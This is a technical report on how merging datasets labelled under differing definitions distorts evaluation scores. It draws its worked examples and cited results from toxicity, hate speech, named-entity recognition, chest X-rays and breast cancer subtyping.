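# Label Harmonization Across Datasets as a Source of Error in Concept Evaluation

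## What a label means and what merging datasets assumes

Label harmonization means converting the labels from several datasets to one common schema, so that researchers can train or test a model on all the data at once. Researchers do this in content moderation, medical imaging and the testing of safety filters for language models, among other fields, usually because each dataset is small or covers only part of the subject. But two datasets may use the same label even though their annotators (the people, or increasingly the AI systems, who assign labels) had different instructions about when to apply it. Testing a model on the merged data then counts some differences between the instructions as mistakes by the model.

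*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a collection of test cases for finding weaknesses in hate speech detectors, includes the comment "You make me sick." It defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at its members for belonging to it. *HateCheck* labels the comment non-hateful because it names no such group. Adding a protected group's name after "You" changes the label to hateful. Perspective API, a toxicity-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, uses a different concept. Its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave the discussion. "You make me sick" fits that description well.

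Suppose a researcher merges a toxicity dataset with a hate speech dataset and renames both positive labels "harmful". The comment is then labeled harmful if it came from the toxicity data and harmless if it came from the hate speech data. A classifier that sees only the text has to give the same answer in both cases, so whether that answer counts as correct depends on which dataset the comment came from. This conflict may not be visible in the merged file, because the comment may well appear there only once.

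### From concept to label

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is the kind of measurement problem social scientists have long faced with concepts such as ideology and democracy. They adapt a four-level framework from political science. The background concept is the whole range of meanings people attach to a word such as "toxicity". The systematized concept is one explicit definition chosen from that range. Instruments are the procedures that apply the definition, and measurements are the results they produce.

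The main instrument for a labelled dataset is the annotation guideline, the written instructions for when a label applies. Annotators judge each item against the guideline, and most datasets then reduce several judgments to one label. The method varies. Wang, Caines and Hutchings (2025) surveyed 135 hate speech datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* and counted 48 that take a simple majority, 27 that bring in additional annotators and nine that discard items on which annotators disagreed. Two teams with the same guideline could therefore publish different labels for the same comment if one required a majority and the other accepted a single positive vote.

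Wallach and colleagues argue that machine learning researchers tend to jump from the background concept straight to an instrument, which leaves it unclear what the instrument measures. Wang and colleagues found no reported definition for 23 of their 135 datasets (17%); 71 used an earlier definition and 41 used a new one. Even a published definition can differ from the one that annotators applied. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires both rudeness and a likely effect on the discussion, while its annotation scheme requires only one of them. Someone deciding whether to merge two datasets may therefore be misled by comparing their published definitions.

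Annotation teams mostly judge their labels by how often annotators give the same item the same label. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), based on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers, describes using agreement as a substitute for validity as a mistake. Annotators can agree while all misreading the concept in the same way. High agreement within one dataset also doesn't ensure that its labels match those in another. Five annotators checked each of the 3,901 candidate cases for HateCheck, and at least four of them confirmed the intended label on 99.4% of the cases. The team removed the rest. The label on "You make me sick." is therefore about as reliable as labels get, but a toxicity dataset would still contradict it.

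### Schemas and crosswalks

A label schema is the set of labels a dataset allows, with their definitions and the relations between them. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) treats the schema as the earlier decision and the guideline as the instructions for applying it. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, 34 datasets use a yes-or-no choice, 24 use several mutually exclusive categories, and 54 arrange their labels in a hierarchy. The survey also warns that two datasets with the same structure can rest on different ideas of hate, and that the shared structure hides this difference.

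To harmonize schemas, researchers usually write a crosswalk, a table that matches each label in one schema to a label in another. *CyberNER* (2025), which combines four cybersecurity text datasets, is a simple example. The datasets label hostile hacking groups as "APT", "HackOrg" or "THREAT_ACTOR", and a crosswalk can map all three to one common label.

Renaming labels works where datasets differ only in the names they use. *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* (2025) describes datasets in the same field that also differ in what they mark. Some cover mainly named entities, while others include generic phrases as well. Renaming doesn't remove that difference, and a model trained on the merged data gets "mixed signals". Road image datasets have a similar problem. In *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2025), Waymo and nuImages treat a cyclist and the bicycle as one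 object, while Cityscapes annotates each separately, so renaming the classes can't make the annotations match. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026), on finding personal information in text, makes the general point that aligning taxonomies does not change the labels themselves.

### Definitional mismatch and what resembles it

Definitional mismatch occurs when two datasets would label the same item differently because their definitions differ. *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026) mentions two hate speech tasks in which one guideline counts only individuals as targets and the other includes groups. Several other problems also produce contradictory or unexpected labels, but they need different remedies.

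The simplest source of conflict between labels is annotator error. Harvey and colleagues limit the term "error" to cases where an annotator does not follow the instructions, for example because of fatigue. A reviewer can correct such a label using the guideline. In a definitional mismatch, a reviewer would accept each label under its own guideline, so more careful annotation would not remove the conflict and might even make it more consistent.

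Annotators can also disagree under a single guideline without anyone making a mistake. The instructions may be ambiguous, the item may contain too little information, or the answer may depend on personal values; Harvey and colleagues treat these as separate problems. An interviewee in Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, recalled uncertainty over whether annotators of driving data should mark a pedestrian on a scooter as relevant. This kind of disagreement can be detected within one dataset if its creators kept the individual judgments, whereas detecting a definitional mismatch requires comparing two datasets.

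Finally, the texts may differ between datasets. A classifier trained on news comments may do badly on tweets because tweets are shorter and full of slang, even though annotators applied the same rule to both. This is called covariate shift, where the items differ but the rule for labeling them stays the same. In concept shift, the rule itself differs, and definitional mismatch is one cause. Datasets commonly differ in both ways, so a drop in score from one to another does not show which shift caused it.

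The direct check is double labelling, in which annotators label the same items under both definitions and researchers count the disagreements. But Wallach and colleagues note that when two instruments rest on different definitions, their results may differ because of the definitions, the way each team put its definition into practice, or both.

### Prescriptive and descriptive guidelines

Guidelines also differ in what they ask annotators to do. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply a given rule and set their own opinions aside, from descriptive annotation, in which they report their own view. A social media company needs prescriptive labels to enforce its content policy, while a researcher studying how opinions about hate speech vary needs descriptive ones.

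To illustrate the contrast, the team gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 annotators. The descriptive group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The prescriptive group answered "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?" and received detailed guidelines. A control group got the prescriptive question with only a short definition. The team measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, a statistic for several annotators where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

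| Group | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive, detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Control, short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group is the most instructive for merging because its members answered exactly the same question as the prescriptive group, yet agreed no more than people giving personal opinions. Annotators given little guidance seem to fall back on their own views, however the question is worded. The gap in agreement would probably be a different size in ordinary data, since the researchers chose only posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. The results are also about agreement and do not show how many posts would end up with a different majority label.

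A descriptive label depends partly on who annotated the text, while a prescriptive label is meant to depend only on the text and the rule. Once a majority vote has reduced both to "hateful" or "not hateful", a user of the merged data can no longer tell which kind a label is. Röttger and colleagues judged four of 11 English-language abuse datasets to be more or less descriptive, five more or less prescriptive, and two not clearly either.

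The purpose of the question also matters. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) asked some participants whether certain features were present in an item, such as obscene language in a comment, and asked others whether the item broke a rule against those same features. Logically, the answers should match. Across clothing, meals, pets and online comments, participants found fewer violations when they judged the rule directly. The effect was weakest for comments, 3.5% of which received significantly different labels, compared with 37.8% of meals. (The team calls the feature labels "descriptive" and would put both of Röttger's kinds of annotation in that category.) Classifiers trained on the feature labels predicted too many violations in all four settings.

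### Scores and what they compare

Most evaluations compare a classifier's outputs with a column of labels. In an invented example, 20 of 100 comments are labelled toxic.

| | Classifier: toxic | Classifier: not toxic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Label: toxic** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Label: not toxic** | 10 | 70 | 80 |
| **Total** | 25 | 75 | 100 |

- Precision is the share of the classifier's positives that carry a positive label: 15/25 = 0.60.
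- Recall is the share of positively labelled items that the classifier finds: 15/20 = 0.75.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which here gives 0.67.
- Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores of all classes. The "not toxic" class has an F1 of 0.90, so macro-F1 is 0.78 (averaged before rounding). Each class weighs the same, however rare it is.
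- Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two sets of labels for chance. The classifier and the labels agree on 85% of comments. Given the row and column totals, chance alone would yield 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65%. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57.
- AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, applies to classifiers that output a score. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive item scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is chance level and 1 is perfect. It needs the scores themselves, so the table cannot supply it.

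All of these figures are calculated with the labels taken as given. If a different labeling guideline moved some comments from one row to the other, the figures would generally change even though the classifier had not. Hartmann and colleagues apply this point to the 83 papers in their survey that treat Perspective mainly as a system to evaluate. They conclude that when a benchmark's labels record offensive language or hate speech, a score shows how closely Perspective tracks that concept, not how well it measures toxicity.

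In this report, concept evaluation covers two kinds of test. The first scores a classifier's outputs against human labels. The second scores a component inside a model, which may be a single neuron, a learned feature, or a probe (a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations to detect a concept). A component's concept alignment is how closely it matches the human labels. Both tests use largely the same metrics and are similarly exposed to mismatched labels, but a probe also learns from labels, so mismatches can affect its training as well as its score. A low score for a component may mean that the model has no internal representation of the concept, or that it has one that follows a different definition.

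### The assumption behind merging

Write f<sub>s</sub>(x) for the label that the guideline of source s, correctly applied, assigns to item x. Merging sources 1, 2 and so on into one answer key assumes that

f<sub>1</sub>(x) = f<sub>2</sub>(x) = … for every item x in the merged set.

Merging datasets assumes that the same rule assigns labels to items in every source. Where annotators may legitimately differ, it assumes that a given item has the same probability of receiving each label in every source.

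Whether the assumption holds depends on how many items the datasets' rules would label differently. "You make me sick." is one such item for a toxicity rule and a hate speech rule. If two datasets held only violent threats against religious groups and remarks about the weather, those two rules would give the same labels throughout, and merging would do no harm. The assumption therefore doesn't require identical guidelines, and the control group's answers suggest that identical wording doesn't guarantee it. Nor does it require similar texts or flawless annotators.

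## How a mismatch in definitions changes a score

The share of items that two definitions would label differently limits how far an error rate can move. Take a fixed set of items with yes-or-no labels. Let s(x) and t(x) be the labels that two definitions give to item x, h(x) the classifier's answer, and d the share of items on which s and t differ. Whenever h is wrong under t, either h is also wrong under s or the two definitions disagree about that item. The error rate under t is therefore at most the error rate under s plus d. The same reasoning works with s and t exchanged, so

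|error under t − error under s| ≤ d.

In *A theory of learning from different domains* (2010), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues call this fact the triangle inequality for classification error and use it to work out when a classifier trained on one dataset will do well on another.

A classifier that is perfect under s reaches the limit. It outputs s(x) for every item, so under t it is wrong on exactly the items where the definitions differ, and its error rate is d.

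For most classifiers, the difference between the two error rates is smaller than the limit. Items on which the definitions agree affect both error rates equally, so only disputed items contribute to the difference. If a classifier agrees with s on half of the disputed items and with t on the other half, its error rate is the same under both definitions. An unchanged error rate is therefore no evidence that the definitions match. Each disputed item counts as an error under exactly one definition, so the two error rates add up to at least d. If d is 0.20, no classifier can have an error rate below 10% under both definitions.

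Estimating d, the share of comments whose label depends on which definition is used, requires labelling the same comments under both definitions. If annotators label 500 comments this way and 100 get different labels, the estimate is 0.20, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.035.

### One thousand comments

Suppose that of the 1,000 comments in a dataset, 100 attack a protected group, 200 are insulting but don't attack a protected group, and 700 are neither. A narrow definition of "toxic" covers only the 100 attacks, while a broad one covers the attacks and the insults, 300 in all. The definitions differ on the 200 insults, so d = 0.20. The table shows the scores of two detectors, each of which applies its own definition perfectly.

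| Detector | Labels | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Narrow | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Narrow | Broad | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Broad | Narrow | 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Broad | Broad | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When scored against the wrong labels, the narrow detector seems to miss two thirds of toxic comments, and the broad one seems to raise two false alarms for every correct detection. Neither detector is faulty, but a developer might respond to the first result by collecting more toxic examples and to the second by raising the threshold.

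F1 fell much further than accuracy, and the bound does not apply to F1. With TP for true positives, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives, F1 equals 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). This formula does not count correctly ignored comments. Adding 99,000 harmless comments to the example shrinks d to 0.002 and raises the narrow detector's accuracy on broad labels to 0.998, but its F1 stays at 0.50. When the concept is rare, as hate speech usually is, two definitions can agree on nearly every item and still produce very different F1 scores.

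A detector that flags all 1,000 comments gets an F1 of 0.46 on the broad labels, almost as high as the perfect narrow detector's. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) give the F1 for flagging everything as 2π/(1+π), where π is the share of items that are positive. They applied this formula to R-Judge, a benchmark in which language models judge whether records of AI agents' actions are unsafe. R-Judge labels 52.7% of its records unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" gets an F1 of 0.690. Five of the 21 models tested scored lower, even though all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

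AUC can fail to reveal the mismatch. If a detector scores attacks highest, insults in the middle and everything else lowest, every toxic comment outscores every non-toxic one under either definition, so its AUC is 1 on both sets of labels. But no single threshold is right for both, because it must be above the insults' scores if only attacks count as toxic and below them if insults count too.

### Pooling the two sets

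Pooling two sets of 1,000 comments with the same mix, one with narrow labels and the other with broad labels, gives 2,000 comments and 400 positive labels. The narrow detector finds 200 of the positives and raises no false alarms. The broad detector finds all 400 but also flags 200 insults labeled negative. Each detector makes 200 apparent mistakes, so both have an accuracy of 0.90. However, the narrow detector's F1 score is 0.67 and the broad detector's is 0.80, because the broad detector has twice as many true positives with the same number of mistakes.

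The datasets need not be the same size. If a share w of the pool carries broad labels, then per 1,000 comments the narrow detector has 100 true positives and 200w false negatives. The broad detector has 100 + 200w true positives and 200(1 − w) false positives. This gives

- F1 of the narrow detector = 1/(1 + w)
- F1 of the broad detector = (1 + 2w)/(2 + w)

| Share with broad labels (w) | Narrow F1 | Broad F1 | Narrow accuracy | Broad accuracy |
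|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The two F1 scores are equal when 2w² + 2w = 1, or w = (√3 − 1)/2 ≈ 0.37. The narrow detector has the higher F1 below that value, and the broad detector has the higher F1 above it. The ranking by accuracy changes at w = 0.50 instead. Between these two values of w, the broad detector ranks first by F1 and the narrow detector ranks first by accuracy.

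The broad detector takes the lead on F1 once the share of the pool labeled under the broad definition exceeds (√(1 + r) − 1)/r, where r is the number of disputed comments for each comment that both definitions call toxic. Here r is 2. If r were 8, the ranking would flip at a quarter of the pool.

The value of w depends on how much data each team happened to publish and on practical limits that researchers set when they merge datasets, not on anything about toxicity. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts to language models, and capped most of them at 10,000 prompts to keep the computation manageable. The cap is sensible, but where definitions conflict, a different one could reverse a ranking.

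Scoring each dataset separately would show the effect of the mismatch. The narrow detector's recall is 1.00 on the comments with narrow labels and 0.33 on those with broad labels, but the pooled recall of 0.50 hides this difference.

### Why a random split can hide the problem

Researchers often train a model on the merged data. They shuffle the pool, train on most of it and test on the rest, so every source contributes to both parts. Suppose the narrow labels come from a forum with long posts and the broad labels from a site with short comments full of slang. A model can learn to recognize the site from the style and label insults as toxic only when the style matches the second site, which would give it a score of 1.00 on every metric.

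A classifier that treats insults the same way on both sites can reach an accuracy of at most 0.90 on an equal mix of the two. The model with the best score therefore applies a different definition of toxicity to each site. Its label for an insult from a third site would depend on which of the first two sites the writing resembles. Scoring each site separately would not reveal this, since the model is perfect on both.

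Models do pick up enough information to tell datasets apart. Fomin trained a simple classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, using the internal activations of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. The classifier was right for 89.1% of prompts, and for 96.6% when it used features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, found that networks trained only to detect disease in chest X-rays often contained enough information to separate images from different hospitals perfectly, even hospitals absent from the training data.

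A model's use of the source can reduce accuracy for some patients even when the definitions match, so it does not by itself show that definitions differ. Compton and colleagues trained models on one hospital's images, added a second hospital's images, and tested on both. They split the test images into four groups by hospital and by the presence of disease, and tracked the lowest accuracy among the groups. In 43% of settings, that accuracy fell after they added the second hospital. They attribute this to a difference in how often the label occurs. One dataset marks pneumonia on 6.82% of images and another on 1.31%, so the hospital becomes a clue to the disease. In 37 of the 47 settings that got worse, accuracy rose for patients whose disease status matched this clue and fell for the others.

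### Leaving out a whole dataset

A leave-one-dataset-out test trains a model on every dataset but one and tests it on the one left out, then repeats this for each dataset. The model gets no labels from the left-out dataset, so it cannot learn a separate rule for it. In the running example, a model that learns the narrow rule from the forum scores an F1 of 0.50 on the second site, and a model that learns the broad rule from the second site scores 0.50 on the forum, compared with 1.00 under the random split.

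Fomin compared the two methods on the 18 prompt datasets. A linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B's activations reached an AUC of 0.996 with random splits and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test, which pools the predictions for all the left-out datasets. Across four language models, the drop ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points. It also varied widely between datasets. When Fomin left a dataset out of training, accuracy on it fell from 97.9% to 96.7% in one case and from 94.5% to 69.1% in another. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, likewise attributed the high scores of a model trained on all their datasets to its having seen images from the test dataset's source.

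Fomin does not attribute this drop to differing definitions, and several of the results point to other causes, so the drop does not measure the size of a definitional mismatch. The left-out dataset may contain unfamiliar kinds of attack or formatting, which would lower the score even if all the datasets shared one definition. On one left-out dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the probe on the much smaller Qwen-3.5-2B caught none. The labels were the same in both tests, so the definition alone cannot explain the difference.

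The benchmark's composition also affects the score. After Fomin merged two closely related datasets, 11 of the remaining 17 contained only malicious or only harmless prompts. In such a dataset, any feature that identifies the source also predicts the label, and accuracy measures only one kind of error. These single-class datasets don't account for the whole gap, which was still 12.5 points across five datasets with a substantial share of each class. Pooled AUC has another weakness in this test because a different classifier scores each left-out dataset, and the classifiers' scores may not be on the same scale.

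A leave-one-dataset-out test can also miss a mismatch. If three of four datasets use the broad definition, leaving out any of the three may barely affect the score, and only the fourth will look difficult. If all four share a definition that the model's eventual users reject, every result may look good. Fomin similarly warns that the test understates the gap in actual use when the datasets were built in similar ways.

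### Three kinds of dataset shift

*A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) aims to standardize the many names for these differences. It defines "dataset shift" as any difference between the joint distributions of items and labels in training and testing. P(x) is how often each kind of item occurs, P(y) is how often each label occurs, P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the item, and P(x|y) is the mix of items that carry a given label.

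| Shift | Stays the same | Changes | Example, starting from the 1,000 comments with narrow labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(y\|x) | P(x) | Annotators apply the narrow rule to a site with different slang |
| Prior probability shift | P(x\|y) | P(y) | A researcher collects 300 attacks of the same kind instead of 100 |
| Concept shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | Annotators apply the broad rule to the same 1,000 comments |

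In their scheme, covariate shift applies to problems where the item determines the label, such as fraud detection, and prior probability shift applies to problems where the label determines the item, such as medical diagnosis, where the disease determines the symptoms. The table gives their definition of concept shift for the first kind of problem, which includes applying a guideline to a comment. Their list of older names for concept shift includes "class definition change".

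In the table's examples, prior probability shift and concept shift both raise the share of positive labels from 10% to 30%, so label frequency alone cannot distinguish them. Reading the positive comments can, because all of them attack a protected group after the prior probability shift, while two thirds are only insults after the concept shift. Shifts are even harder to tell apart when the new data has no labels. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) notes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish prior probability shift from covariate shift.

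The strict definition of concept shift requires the same mix of items in both datasets. Merged datasets rarely meet it, because teams that write their own guidelines usually collect their own texts too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues briefly mention the case where P(x) and P(y|x) both change. They considered it rarer than the other shifts and so hard that they called it "impossible to solve" at the time. It is hard, but it seems unlikely to be rare in data merged across projects.

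### The error of the best joint classifier

The theory of domain adaptation, which studies how well a classifier trained on one dataset works on another, uses a single number for how well one classifier can satisfy both. Ben-David and colleagues define a domain as a distribution of items together with a labelling function. For two domains, they consider the classifier whose error rates on the two have the smallest sum, among all classifiers of the type in use. That sum is the joint error, λ. Apart from a term for the uncertainty of finite samples, they prove that

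target error ≤ source error + ½ × divergence + λ,

where the source is the domain that supplies the training data and the target is the one where the classifier will be used. The divergence measures how much the two distributions of items differ in ways that matter to classifiers of that type.

In the running example, the same comments appear under both definitions, so the divergence is zero. Any classifier's error rates under the two definitions add up to at least d, and the narrow detector's add up to exactly d, so λ = d = 0.20. The formula gives 0 + 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 for the narrow detector, which is its actual error under the broad labels. Ben-David and colleagues write that if λ is large, "there is no classifier that performs well on both" domains.

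Researchers can approximate the divergence from unlabelled items by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. Estimating λ requires target labels, and researchers with enough of those would have little need for the source data. Ben-David and colleagues expected labelling functions to differ little in practice, so they left λ out of their experiments on Amazon reviews. This was reasonable because they labelled one or two stars as negative and four or five as positive for every type of product. The same assumption may not hold for datasets from teams with separate guidelines.

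Much later work tries to reduce the divergence by training a model on features that look alike in both domains. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that even a divergence of zero may not be enough. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show why with a small numerical example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. The source items are numbers spread evenly from −1 to 0, with a positive label above −½. The target items run from 1 to 2, with a positive label below 1½. One rule, "positive between −½ and 1½", is perfect on both. If both sets are shifted to run from 0 to 1, their distributions match exactly, but the positive labels are in the upper half of the source and the lower half of the target. Every classifier is then right about each number in one domain and wrong about it in the other, so its two error rates add up to 1.

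The joint error, λ, therefore depends on whether the classifier can recognize the source. For a model that can tell the forum from the other site, λ is zero. Without the differences in style, λ is 0.20. A model that cannot recognize the source cannot learn a separate rule for each one, but the rules still conflict. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making classifiers depend less on the source or make-up of their training data. None closed the gap, and their effects on the leave-one-dataset-out results ranged from a loss of 1.75 points to a gain of 0.7. Conflicting definitions could produce such a result, but so could an overlap between the features that identify a dataset and those that identify an attack. Fomin's measurements suggest the overlap.

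Zhao and colleagues also derive a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the two labelling functions. They compute this average separately over each dataset's items and use the smaller value. This value equals d when both datasets contain the same items and the labels are yes or no, and it is zero under covariate shift.

### Why more data does not average it away

A large dataset can smooth out random label errors, but it may not smooth out conflicts caused by different definitions. For example, 200 of the 1,000 narrow labels could change because careless annotators get one label in five wrong, whatever the comment, or because the dataset switches to the broad definition.

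| Comments | Number | Labels changed by random errors (expected) | Labels changed by the broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a protected group | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| Merely insulting | 200 | 40 | 200 |
| Neither | 700 | 140 | 0 |

Random errors leave four fifths of the insults with their original label, so the majority label among similar comments becomes a more reliable guide to the original rule as the dataset grows. The switch in definition changes labels on only one kind of comment, and always in the same direction. A class that one schema lacks produces a similarly one-sided pattern.

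These comments are borderline only in that they lie between the two rules. Annotators may find comments such as "You make me sick" easy to judge.

If a share w of the pooled labels follows the broad definition, the fraction of insults labelled toxic approaches w as the data grows. A model that cannot recognize the source of an example then gets the highest accuracy by flagging insults when w is above one half and not flagging them when it is below. More data in the same proportions only reinforces that result, but more data from one source can reverse it. In a related result, Ben-David and colleagues observe that biased source data cannot reduce the error below some positive constant. In a calculation modelled on their review data, 3,130 labelled target examples were enough for the error bound to be lowest with no source data, even when an unlimited amount was available.

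Random label errors and mismatched definitions also affect test scores differently. If random errors flip each test label with probability ρ, a classifier's expected measured error is ρ + (1 − 2ρ) × its true error. At ρ = 0.20, a perfect classifier appears to have an error of 20%, and one with a true error of 10% appears to have an error of 26%. As long as ρ is below one half, the better classifier still scores better on average. When definitions don't match, the better classifier can score lower, as the ranking flip shows. A bigger test set doesn't fix this. With 100,000 comments in the original proportions instead of 1,000, the narrow detector's expected accuracy on broad labels stays at 0.80, while the standard error falls from 1.3 to 0.13 percentage points.

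Reidsma and Carletta show in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* that machine learning can tolerate unreliable labels as long as the disagreement between annotators looks like random noise. When the disagreement follows a pattern, a model can learn that pattern along with the real regularities in the data, which makes its scores look better than they should. A model that learns a separate rule for each site is an extreme case.

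Disagreement within a single dataset may not be random either. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009), in *Learning with Annotation Noise*, assume that annotators' differing leanings show mainly in hard cases. They find that these cases do little damage when the learning algorithm minimizes the number of wrong answers. With the voted perceptron, a common algorithm at the time, hard cases in the training data could cause wrong predictions on undisputed test items. Conflicting labels can therefore do more harm in training than d indicates, because the bound compares two scores of one fixed classifier, and training on such labels changes the classifier.

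## When the set of classes differs or changes over time

In the 1,000-comment example, both definitions used the same two labels. Real schemas often differ in the number of classes too. Suppose one dataset sorts comments into "attack", "insult" and "neither". A second dataset can differ from this schema in four ways.

| Case | What the second dataset does | Effect on a classifier that applies the first schema perfectly |
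|---|---|---|
| Absent class | Its creators left out insults altogether | None, but an imperfect classifier's "insult" answers can never be right |
| Folded class | Its annotators label insults "attack" | Every insult counts as an error |
| Split class | Its annotators divide attacks into "threat" and "slur" | The answer "attack" matches neither label |
| Unannotated class | Its annotators mark only attacks, and the rest counts as "neither" | Every insult it finds counts as a false alarm |

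Leaving a class unannotated merges it into the negatives. This is easier to overlook than other mergers because the file contains no label that might make a reader suspicious.

### Missing annotations that count as negatives

This problem is common in named-entity recognition, the task of marking names of people, genes, products and so on in a text. Each biomedical dataset typically has labels for only some types of entity, and *Effective Multi-Task Learning for Biomedical Named Entity Recognition* (2025) points out that training one model on the combined datasets without adjustment wrongly assumes that annotators marked every type in all of them. For example, a dataset about genes may contain many mentions of diseases that nobody labeled.

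The equivalent in object detection is the background, the label for any part of an image where no annotator drew a box. *Object Detection with a Unified Label Space from Multiple Datasets* (2020) gives the example of human faces, which appear in both the COCO and WiderFace datasets but are labeled only in WiderFace. A detector trained in the usual way on both learns that a face is an object in one set of images and background in the other. Merging the label sets therefore creates a background category that differs from the one in each dataset. Similarly, labels such as "non-entity", "non-toxic" and "safe" mean only that an item belongs to none of the classes that dataset's annotators were looking for.

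Suppose two datasets each contain 100 disease mentions, but only one dataset marks them. A perfect tagger finds all 200, so its recall on the merged data is 1.00, but its precision is 0.50 because the 100 unmarked mentions count as false positives. Scoring diseases only on the dataset that marks them would bring its precision back to 1.00.

*CleanCoNLL* (2023) gives some idea of how much two projects can differ on identical text. CoNLL-03 marks named entities in news articles, and AIDA links names in the same articles to Wikipedia. Of the 34,941 entities in a revised version of CoNLL-03, 7,369 (21.1%) have no link in AIDA. Some had no Wikipedia article at the time, and some common names, such as "EU", lack a link for no clear reason. Others lack a link because the definitions differ. For example, CoNLL-03 marks "Boeing 707" as an entity, while AIDA links only "Boeing". The 21.1% covers all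 three causes, so the share due to definitions is smaller.

Researchers can also create false negatives when they merge label sets. *Label Unification for Cross-Dataset Generalization in Cybersecurity NER* reduced four datasets, with between 5 and 21 entity types each, to four common types: organization, system, vulnerability and malware. Any label that fitted none of these became "non-entity". Models trained on the reduced labels were biased towards predicting "non-entity", and models that kept the original labels had a 5–15% lower ratio of missed entities. Training on all four datasets together gave mixed results.

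| Test dataset | F1 after training on that dataset alone | F1 after training on all four |
|---|---|---|
| DNRTI | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| ATTACKER | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| APTNER | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| CYNER | 0.39 | 0.37 |

Mapping the datasets to common labels left some conflicts in place, such as "Dridex", which is malware in APTNER and a system in DNRTI. It also created new ones. DNRTI's label for sample files became "malware", while APTNER's label for files became "non-entity", so the word "sample" now has contradictory labels. "Linux" is a system in APTNER and CYNER but a non-entity in DNRTI, where only the "Tool" label maps to "system".

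The team attributes the two losses to noise from the unification. That is plausible, but they also found that models did worse on a dataset the more its vocabulary differed from that of their training data (a correlation of −0.74), and they consider such differences a simpler explanation for many of the errors. They also tried a model with a separate output layer for each dataset's original, finer labels. On most of the datasets, it did about as well as the models with unified labels.

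### A six-class classifier on five-class data

The clearest measurement of a mismatch between class sets comes from breast cancer research. Breast tumours fall into molecular subtypes, which can inform treatment. PAM50, a standard scheme based on 50 genes, has five: Luminal A, Luminal B, HER2-enriched, Basal-like and Normal-like. METABRIC, a large patient dataset, has a sixth, claudin-low. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) trained a logistic regression on the activity of 412 genes in 958 METABRIC patients. They tested it on two cohorts with PAM50 labels, TCGA-BRCA (987 patients) and GSE21653 (266 patients). GSE21653 has data for only 369 of the genes, so they refitted the classifier on those.

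The classifier called 75 of the TCGA-BRCA tumours claudin-low, and all 75 counted as errors because PAM50 has no such label. This problem isn't visible in the overall accuracy on TCGA-BRCA, which was 73.8%, the same as on METABRIC patients the classifier had not seen in training.

The remedy is a mask that sets the probability of every class missing from the target schema to zero, rescales the others to sum to 1, and picks the largest. Suppose the classifier gives a tumour a probability of 0.40 for claudin-low, 0.35 for Basal-like and 0.25 for the other four subtypes together. The mask changes the answer from claudin-low to Basal-like, with a probability of 0.35/0.60 = 0.58.

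With the mask, accuracy rose from 73.76% to 79.74% on TCGA-BRCA (59 more correct answers) and from 63.16% to 68.42% on GSE21653 (14 more). The mask affects only the answers for tumours called claudin-low, so the classifier's second choice must have been correct for 59 of the 75 such tumours in TCGA-BRCA.

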